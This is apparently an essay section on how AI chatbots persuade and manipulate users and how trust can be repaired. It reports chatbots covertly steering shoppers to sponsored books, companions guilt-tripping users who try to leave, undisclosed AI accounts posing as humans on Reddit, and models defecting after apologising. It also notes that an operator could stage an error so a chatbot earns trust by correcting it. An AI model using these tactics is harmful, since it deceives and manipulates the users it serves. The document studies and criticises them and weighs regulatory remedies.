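The recent experiments with language models also provide more evidence about errors than about hidden motives. Smith and colleagues exposed their adviser's hidden incentive while people were still talking to it, but they did not test ways to regain trust. The closest test of repair is Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), in which 120 people talked to Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then gave them a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

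The three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoids damaging a chatbot's credibility. That goes too far, because nobody rated Drew before the correction and no comparison group saw Drew without an error. The ratings show only that people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself than when another source corrected it.

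Some participants took the correction as evidence of good character. One wrote that Drew's willingness to correct itself "makes him appear more honest," although the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. Sen and Lee also cite work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people thought agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none. An operator could therefore plant a harmless mistake, have the chatbot correct it, and use the resulting trust to sell something.

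*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users can judge an agent by its record. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 21% of the time and the consistently right one 67%. Without this feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

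*When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task. People's trust was lower after a run of misleading AI explanations that they had detected and higher after a run of correct ones, though the correlations were modest (−0.28 and 0.32).

Good conduct can rebuild trust only if users can tell that it is good, as the players in the trust game could when the $9 arrived. After an agent is caught with a hidden sponsor, a shopper has no such evidence that its recommendations are impartial. She may keep distrusting an agent that has reformed, or gradually start relying again on one that hasn't.

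### Reddit users and the Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some also drew on guesses about the other person's age, gender and politics, based on their earlier posts. The researchers reported in a draft of their findings that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

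The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. Many members responded angrily. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, saying its insights were important and its risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the experiment and said the company was making legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter ethical review.

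In this case the accounts were gone, so members had no agent to forgive. They had to decide whether to trust the researchers, the university and one another, because any persuasive stranger on the forum might now be a machine. Anyone can check whether the paper has been published, but they can't easily tell from outside whether the university's reviews have become stricter.

The anger does not show how many people changed their behaviour. The people who commented on the moderators' announcement chose to do so, and even those who were furious may have returned to debating the next day. A better test would compare how often regular members posted before and after the announcement, and make the same comparison for similar, unaffected forums.

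### Advertising in ChatGPT

In early December 2025, some ChatGPT users, including paying subscribers, posted screenshots of the chatbot suggesting services from companies such as Peloton and Target in unrelated conversations. They thought the suggestions looked like advertising. OpenAI replied that it was not testing advertising and that nobody had paid for the suggestions, but Mark Chen, its chief research officer, admitted that the company had fallen short and said it had turned off such suggestions. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test labelled advertising with some users in the United States, and the test began the following month.

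OpenAI's users had inferred an ulterior motive, and the company denied it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, denial was the best response for someone who was innocent, and it worked best when an independent board confirmed it. OpenAI's users had no such confirmation. Real advertising arrived within weeks, and although that did not make the earlier denial false, some users may well have remembered it as false. Switching off the suggestions was a better repair in one respect, because users could see whether the suggestions stopped.

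Complaints and screenshots show that some users minded the advertising, but not whether they used ChatGPT less. The total number of users doesn't show this either, because new users can offset those who leave. OpenAI could find out by withholding advertising from a random group of accounts and comparing how often those users and the others came back.

People may change their use of a chatbot less than their anger suggests. Nearly two-thirds of the people whom Xu and colleagues surveyed found advertising in chatbot answers unacceptable. Yet when Salvi and colleagues told readers that a chatbot had been promoting sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The two studies asked different people about different things, and giving up a free book is not the same as giving up a chatbot, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about predicting behavior from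 complaints.

### Whom users blame

After a dishonest recommendation, users could blame the agent that wrote it, the company that instructed the agent, the sponsor that paid for it, or AI in general. Where they place the blame affects what could restore their trust. An apology from the agent, for example, will do little for someone who blames the company's business model.

Studies differ on whether people lose trust in the chatbot, the organisation behind it, or AI assistants in general. Participants in the campaign experiment blamed the organisation behind the chatbot for its instructions. The two women whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed about their companions' commercial motives blamed the company and still loved their companions. Trust in AI assistants in general fell after Smith and colleagues' experiment. But people can also judge chatbots separately. In Sen and Lee's experiment, those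 who saw one chatbot, Dr. Kerry, correct another, Drew, gave Dr. Kerry a higher trustworthiness rating (5.29 against 4.79).

None of these studies asked people to divide the blame between the agent, the company and the sponsor. How they would divide it probably depends on what they can see. On Reddit, users could name a university and a research team, so they directed their complaints there. A companion with a name and a remembered history may take blame that belongs to its maker. The company could then retire that character and introduce a new one with the same instructions, and users who had blamed the old character might trust the new one without good reason.

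### Apologies and changes that users can check

An apology from an agent designed to persuade may itself be an attempt to persuade. An operator can test several apologies and keep the one that retains the most users. An operator choosing by trust alone among the apologies that Rogers and his colleagues tested would have picked the one that didn't mention the lie.

Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot can apologise at all. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sets out the objection that an apology requires beliefs and intentions, which a chatbot arguably lacks. Even if a chatbot can apologise, a person who regrets a lie may carry that regret into the next conversation, whereas a shopping chatbot will push the same books to the next customer unless the operator changes its training or instructions.

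Apologies from language models also don't reliably predict what the models do next. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of copies of the same model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had gone. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The models could apologise before choosing their next move.

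In games between two copies of the same model, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96% of the time after apologising for a betrayal, Gemini 3.1 Pro 99%, Claude Opus 4.8 73% and Mistral Large 3 only 48%. When Mistral gave "repair trust" as its reason, about half of the games still ended with both copies betraying each other. In another experiment, the models could pay compensation along with an apology. Both copies then cooperated when GPT-5.5 or Gemini paid, but this did not hold for Claude or Mistral. Even an apology with compensation is therefore a reliable sign of cooperation only if the model making it has a record of cooperating afterwards. No humans took part in these games, so the percentages do not carry over to shopping or companionship.

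Companies can also apologise, and they have more power than a chatbot to change things. In a review of research on company apologies, Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi (2025) report that people find an apology more sincere when it mentions changes in procedure. But a company can mention a change without making one, so its apology deserves trust only if someone outside the company can check whether the change was made.

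The most direct way to repair trust is to remove the incentive. A shop that stops taking payment for recommendations has less reason to steer its customers, and a companion app that charges a flat fee gains less from an extra ten minutes of conversation. Users can see some of these changes, such as a new price, but they cannot see whether a publisher is still secretly paying the shop.

An outside audit can address that. An auditor could measure what Qiu and Mei call commercial influence by asking the chatbot for thousands of recommendations and comparing how often it suggests a product with and without a sponsor. Kim and colleagues' second experiment gives some idea of what independent evidence can do. When an accountancy board cleared an applicant who had denied acting dishonestly, people rated her integrity at 5.30, compared with an average of 5.11 before any accusation in a pilot study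 with other students. But that applicant was innocent, and an auditor who certifies that a guilty company has reformed might convince fewer people. Users also have to trust the auditor, and an audit can go out of date the next time the company changes the model.

Publishing the agent's instructions lets anyone look for a hidden goal without waiting for an auditor. But the published text may differ from the one the agent runs on, and training can give a model a bias that the instructions don't mention. Few users would read the text, so the main benefit might come from journalists and researchers who compare it with how the agent behaves. Publication and auditing therefore work better together than either does alone.

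Restored trust is good for users only if the agent deserves it. In the trust game, players lost money by distrusting a partner who had reformed. But a shopper who forgives a chatbot that still has a secret sponsor is open to the same covert persuasion again. An experiment on repairing trust should therefore vary both whether the agent changes and what it says. After exposing a sponsored chatbot, researchers could remove the sponsor for half of the users and secretly keep it for the rest, then give users in each half an apology, an auditor's accurate report or nothing. If the apology raised trust equally in both halves, it would be persuading users regardless of whether the chatbot had changed. A useful repair would raise trust only among users whose chatbot had lost its sponsor.

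## What honesty should be required of AI agents

Apologies and audits come after an agent has misled somebody. Regulators and developers can also decide in advance how honest an agent has to be. They could adopt any of four norms, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

- **Truthfulness:** the agent says nothing false.
- **Identity disclosure:** the agent tells users that it is an AI.
- **Intent disclosure:** the agent tells users its goal, its sponsor and its method.
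- **Loyalty:** the agent does not pursue a sponsor's goal against the user's interests, even openly.

An agent can meet the strong norm of loyalty to its users while breaking the weaker norm of disclosing its intent. For example, a chatbot that talks people out of a conspiracy theory without revealing its aim may still be loyal to them. Regulators who want agents to be loyal and to disclose their intent therefore have to require both.

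### The norms applied to sales, companionship and advocacy

The table shows what each norm would mean for a bookshop's sponsored chatbot, a companion chatbot whose user says goodbye, and a chatbot that argues for a campaign's policy.

| Norm | Bookshop chatbot | Companion | Campaign chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Never denies having a sponsor, but may undersell other books | Never claims a need it does not have, but may say it has one more thing to tell the user | Invents no facts, but may leave out inconvenient ones |
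| Identity disclosure | Says it is an AI | Says it is an AI | Says it is an AI |
| Intent disclosure | Says who pays, which books it promotes and how it treats the others | Says that its maker gains from longer conversations and that its goodbyes aim to prolong them | Names the campaign, the position it defends and the way it argues |
| Loyalty | Does not steer a reader to a book that suits her less | Lets the user go | Argues only in ways that leave the user better informed |

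Requiring agents to be truthful would have done little on its own for the readers in the book experiments. The chatbots rarely contradicted the catalogue, and much of their influence seems to have come from describing rival books without enthusiasm. The campaign chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so an agent like it could fully meet this norm and still shift opinions a good deal. Companions would have to change more, since "I exist solely for you" is false of an app with many users. But they could still use the tactic that kept people longest, which was saying they had one more thing to tell the user, because that may be true. The norm also fits role-play badly, because a user who has asked for a jealous boyfriend knows that his lines are fiction.

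A stricter honesty rule would forbid false impressions as well as false statements. A sponsored chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser gives a false impression even if every sentence it writes is accurate. The operator can correct that impression only by revealing the sponsor, so the stricter rule would in effect require intent disclosure.

Of the four norms, requiring agents to disclose that they are AI has the weakest experimental support, at least for agents that people already recognise as chatbots. Labelling the campaign chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference to its influence, and knowing that a companion is artificial does not seem to stop people from growing attached to it. Disclosure matters more where people could mistake an AI for a person, as on r/changemyview, where AI accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience.

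The best support for intent disclosure comes from advocacy, where showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. The evidence from sales is weaker, partly because the labels in the book experiments identified the sponsored books but didn't explain how the chatbot would treat the others. A fuller notice might read, "We earn more when you buy a book marked Sponsored. This assistant praises those books and points out the faults of the others." Few shops would want to publish that, and a shop that had to might well change its chatbot first, which would protect even customers who never read notices.

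Disclosure may embolden operators to exaggerate, as it did the advisers in the coin-jar experiments once they had disclosed their conflict of interest. Requiring operators to disclose their methods too should limit this, since they would have to admit the exaggeration. For AI companions, the notice should probably come from the app rather than the companion, because users may find it harder to leave a companion that has just explained what its maker stands to gain.

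Loyalty is a stronger requirement than disclosure, and it matters because some influence survives disclosure. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that manipulated people may make choices that promote the manipulator's welfare and not their own. The harmful adviser is the clearest case for requiring loyalty, because some users still moved a long way toward its position after flags had exposed its tactics. The book experiments support the requirement less, because the sponsored novels were no worse on average and readers thought their books suited them about equally well whichever chatbot they had used. It's hard to say that steering harmed a reader who enjoyed her novel, although it could do harm if the product were expensive or risky.

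A rule of loyalty also needs a way to determine what the user's interests are. This is easy for a companion chatbot when a user says goodbye, because she has said she wants to leave. A shopper who asks for a short thriller has also told the chatbot what she wants. It is harder with policies, because people disagree about which ones serve their interests, and a campaign that believes in its cause will always consider itself loyal. When a chatbot advocates for a policy, the rule can therefore sensibly govern how it argues but not which side it takes.

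### Hidden and open manipulation

Whether disclosure is enough depends partly on what makes manipulation wrong, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026), most accounts treat manipulation as one of three things: bypassing or undermining a person's reason, a kind of trickery, or a kind of pressure.

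In a 2019 account that has been influential in the debate about digital technology, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. If they are right, influence that has been disclosed is no longer manipulation. A campaign chatbot may still change the mind of a voter who has read its instructions, but it would be persuading her openly.

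But the disclosure has to reveal the right thing. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label learns of the shop's interest but not that the chatbot is underselling other books, so on this account it is still manipulating her. Other philosophers hold that for something to count as manipulation, only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. On their view, the label might be enough if she understood from it that the chatbot was there to sell her that book.

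Critics of the hidden-influence account point to guilt trips, which are often obvious. In *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, who thinks she should save her money, tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Barnhill counts this as manipulation even though Janice may know exactly what he is doing. In a matching example, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father tells her repeatedly that she did wrong, and she feels guilty enough to return it. Barnhill does not count this as manipulation.

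Janice's guilt is appropriate when it is about the money, but not when it is about the holiday. Barnhill builds on Robert Noggle, who argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. A companion's plea to stay fits this account well. If the companion feels nothing when its user logs off, the user's guilt about leaving is as misplaced as Janice's about the holiday, even if a notice explains the tactic. Noggle's latest version also covers pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement. A user who stays for another ten minutes when she knows she needs to sleep would be an example.

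Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. On this account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons to do so. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness but later preferred indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" suggests laziness, while many manipulators are clever schemers. A company that tests several goodbyes and keeps whichever one holds users longest is indifferent in this sense, even if users see through the goodbye or nobody at the company ever thought about guilt.

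Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from an earlier experiment because those instructions had persuaded people best. The instructions also happened to call for facts and evidence. If a campaign chose them only because they worked, Klenk's definition would count the campaign as manipulative, even though its chatbot gave voters real reasons. Klenk can accept this because manipulation, as he defines it, is not always wrong. But it means that a regulator could not simply ban everything the definition covers.

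Klenk mainly objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If a car dealer plays on a customer's pride and the customer notices, the account implies that the dealer hasn't manipulated anyone, even though he did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. The account also implies that people who could have noticed the manipulation bear some responsibility for stopping it. Klenk expects this to lead to bad policy, because governments find it easier to educate the public than to regulate manipulators.

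Defenders of the account can reply that Janice knew what her father was trying to do and considered it when deciding, so the decision was still hers. Her father may have given her a bad reason, or pressed her so hard that it amounted to coercion. Either could be wrong without being manipulation.

This is partly a dispute about a word, and regulators don't have to settle it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill later suggested that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction from medical ethics between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it. The first kind works outside a person's awareness,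 while the second stirs up emotions that the person is conscious of and that pull against their considered judgement. Disclosure directly addresses the first kind by making the person aware of the influence, but it may do little about the second, which the person could already see.

People also seem to object to open pressure. When an AI companion responded to a user's goodbye by physically restraining them in role-play, people who read the exchange thought its maker more deserving of a lawsuit than when it replied neutrally. This is a reason to limit some tactics whether or not users can see them.

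### The publicity test

Regulators and developers can avoid defining manipulation by asking whether the operator could openly acknowledge an influence to the person it targets. Philosophers call this a publicity test. In Kant's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a maxim "which I cannot divulge without defeating my own purpose" must stay secret if it is to succeed. Thaler and Sunstein take their version in *Nudge* from John Rawls. In its simplest form, it rules out any government policy that officials could not, or would not, justify openly to the people they govern.

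A product manager can use the test when designing an agent by writing down the sentence that would have to appear on the screen, such as "our companion sounds hurt when you leave because people then stay longer." If nobody at the company would approve that sentence, the company should drop the tactic.

The test is not a complete standard. Open pressure can pass it, because an AI companion that begs a user to stay is already acknowledging what it wants. *Nudge* describes arranging choices to steer people without removing any option, and *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that such steering can be unacceptable even when it satisfies Rawls's publicity principle.

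A method can also pass the test because it is described vaguely. "We help readers discover books from our partners" and "we describe our partners' rivals in fewer words" may both be true of the same chatbot, but only the first would look good in an advertisement. The test therefore has to use a description of the method that is as detailed as the operator's instructions to the chatbot.

It is also unclear how completely disclosure must defeat a purpose for that purpose to count as illegitimate. The campaign chatbot kept about half of its influence after disclosure and the labelled shopping chatbot kept most of its influence, so disclosure did not completely defeat either purpose. That does not make the purposes legitimate, because flattery can work even on people who know it is insincere. An operator using flattery could truthfully say that disclosure had not stopped it from working.

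The test can also be too strict. A chatbot that corrects a false belief might be much less effective if it announced its aim. Kant avoided this problem by imagining an ideal, rational public, which would presumably weigh the evidence on its merits. On that reading, the question is whether well-informed and reasonable people would accept the influence. Experiments on users can inform the answer but cannot settle it. An operator that passes the test would still have to tell users about the influence, because a policy can be defensible even when the people it affects know nothing about it.

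Thaler and Sunstein's practical argument for the principle is that a government faces embarrassment, or worse, if people discover a policy it can't defend. This argument is weaker for a chatbot that steers one shopper at a time in private. If few people notice the steering and nobody publishes the chatbot's instructions, the operator, which judges its own compliance, has little to fear from breaking the principle.

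### The rules in force

Laws and developers' own rules cover different parts of this. Most of the laws deal with identity.

| Rule | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Tactics | Requires significant harm or the likelihood of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Identity | Goal, sponsor and method |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Intent, in political advertising | Does not govern AI chatbots |
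| California's bot law | Identity | A bot that identifies itself can hide its goal |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Identity, with some safety duties | Pleading with adult users |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Identity and tactics | Relies heavily on the model's judgement |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Intent and tactics | Some promises cover only OpenAI's own products |
| OpenAI's advertising principles | Sponsorship, and keeping it out of answers | Do not cover other companies' agents |

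Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Digital Omnibus amendments did not postpone this requirement. Nearly everyone found it obvious that the campaign chatbot was an AI, so an operator could comply fully, with a label or perhaps without one, and lose no influence.

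Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be likely to. These conditions are much like those in a 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote. A chatbot that talks someone into risky investments could well meet them. One that sells someone the wrong novel almost certainly doesn't, and neither does a companion chatbot that delays a goodbye by a minute, although months of such delays might.

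The word "purposefully" could also cause problems. Suppose a company tells a model to increase the time people spend in an app, and the model learns to sound lonely, a tactic nobody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses to such cases, from denying that manipulation requires intention to denying that the software manipulates anyone. A response between these holds the designer responsible for not taking enough care to prevent the behavior. A law based on that response would suit companion apps better, because the regulator would only have to show that the company had failed to check.

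Regulation 2024/900 comes closest to requiring disclosure of intent. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as advertisements and to identify their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main parameters and logic of the selection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend extending this approach to persuasive chatbots, in addition to the AI label. A rule copied directly from the regulation would reveal the sponsor and the targeting, but not necessarily how the chatbot was instructed to argue.

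California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot complies if it clearly discloses that it is a bot. The state's companion-chatbot law, passed in 2025, requires a notice that the companion is artificial when a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and regularly remind users they know to be minors to take a break. These reminders make it easier for users to think of leaving, but do not stop the companion from objecting when they try.

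Developers' rules go further on tactics. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude not to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The document generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but concedes that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It says that firm rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Sponsored persuasion looks like a case for firm rules by that standard, because an operator that profits from every sale has a reason to tell the model that steering users towards a purchase is helpful curation.

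In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives from whoever deploys it, to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. OpenAI acknowledges that such commitments go beyond what anyone can measure directly from the model's behaviour, so outsiders largely have to take its word. The promise about system messages does not bind a campaign or a shop that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model.

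That gap matters because models have generally followed such operators' instructions. The campaign chatbot, which was instructed to conceal its goal, ran on an OpenAI model, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promoted sponsored books when instructed to. The Anthropic model in the book experiments was older than the published constitution, so the result does not test that document.

### Separating advice from sales

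The most promising remedy for shops is to keep paid promotion out of the advice their AI agents give. The book experiments give a rough idea of the effect, since users of the neutral chatbot chose sponsored books less than half as often as users of the openly pushy one. Keeping promotion out would therefore remove most of the steering without users having to notice anything. Sponsors would lose most of the extra sales, so shops would have a strong reason to resist the change.

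Qiu and Mei report that OpenAI's advertising principles already promise that the labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers do not influence those answers. The separation is less firm than it sounds, because OpenAI selects advertisements partly by their relevance to the conversation and may personalise them using past chats. Microsoft's Copilot ties advertisements to the conversation a little more closely, with an "ad voice" that introduces each one and explains how it relates to what the user has been discussing. A user could easily mistake that explanation for part of the advice.

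Separation also becomes harder to define as the influence becomes less visible. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence. At the most visible, an agent mentions a product. Below that, it frames a whole category favourably, for instance by making cruises sound better than other holidays. It can also redirect what the user does next, such as which tool or website they use, and over a long period it can shape what they want. A company can label a product mention, but it is much less clear where the label would go if an assistant had made someone keener on cruises over the course of a year.

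Some commercial influence has no sponsor. A shop's chatbot may favour the shop's own brand, which Qiu and Mei regard as a matter for antitrust law. A seller may also write a product description that steers the chatbot without the shop's knowledge. The shop cannot disclose influence it does not know about, so the remedy in that case is better security.

### Limits on tactics

Separating advertisements from conversation does not help with AI companions, because there is usually no advertisement to move and the company benefits from the conversation continuing. A notice that the agent is trying to persuade might help some users, but others stay even after they have noticed the company's motive. Limits on persuasive tactics work whether or not the user notices anything.

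The usual objection to banning manipulation is that nobody can draw the line between it and rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output as that which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, but they admit that it is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. People often want a coach to persuade them, so a ban on anything that plays on emotion would take away services they have chosen. The researchers who tried to label the harmful adviser's tactics agreed only moderately with one another, which suggests that a regulator judging single sentences would do no better.

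Regulators can avoid much of this by writing narrow rules and testing them on many conversations. For example, a rule could require a companion app to answer a user's goodbye with a goodbye and no question, plea or teaser. An auditor could send a few hundred scripted goodbyes to each app, much as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies that break the rule. The app Flourish used none of the tactics in their audit, so compliance is possible. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, since a companion app should not just say goodbye to someone who has just mentioned suicide.

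A similar rule could protect shoppers from underselling. An auditor could compare the length of a chatbot's descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored products and the number of caveats in each. In the book experiments these differences were large, and anyone with the transcripts could have measured them without judging whether a particular sentence was manipulative. Operators would no doubt look for tactics that the auditor wasn't counting. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest other checks that could catch some of these tactics, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model manipulate them.

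Limits on tactics also address the complaint that disclosure puts the burden on users. A person who talks to five agents a day would have to read five notices and keep all five motives in mind. Many users seem to think the responsibility belongs mainly to companies. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people about false or misleading output from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Participants held developers and the platforms that host the technology responsible, and users to a lesser extent. The study was about errors such as outdated information, and people might well blame a company more for steering them on purpose.

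### Binding disclosure for advocacy

Intent disclosure is best suited to advocacy. A campaign chatbot has no neutral advice to separate from its message, and a state that restricted how campaigns may argue would be interfering with political speech. Telling voters who is behind the chatbot, what it is meant to achieve and how it argues lets them judge the message without restricting it.

A campaign can lie in the notice, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor would have to compare the notice with the chatbot's actual instructions and behaviour. Half-truths are probably a bigger problem than outright lies. A notice that the chatbot "shares information about local issues" may be accurate but tell voters almost nothing. The law could prevent this by prescribing the notice's form. For example, it could require one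 sentence stating the position the chatbot defends, followed by any instruction to keep something from the user.

Warning fatigue is harder to deal with. Nobody has followed users who see intent notices every week, and people may learn to click past them as they do with cookie banners. The identity labels that the AI Act requires could make this worse, because most of them will repeat what people already know and so get them used to ignoring notices next to a chat window. Regulators could keep the AI label small and reserve a more prominent notice for agents with a sponsor's goal, so that the prominent notice always gives users new information.

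The most serious objection is that disclosure would weaken legitimate advocacy. A health department might want a chatbot to persuade people to get vaccinated, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see such agents as an attractive way for governments and other institutions to inform people and build support. If disclosure halves the department's influence, some people will stay unvaccinated who would otherwise have changed their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people who dislike being persuaded by a chatbot may come to dislike the cause it promotes.

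A health department may lose less from disclosure than the campaign experiment suggests, since an honest department would not have told its chatbot to hide anything and would have no such instruction to disclose. It could also benefit from the notice by using it to link to its evidence and offer a conversation with a human. Some loss would remain, but exempting good causes from the rule is not workable. Someone in government would have to decide which causes were good, and voters could not see the aims of the exempt chatbots.
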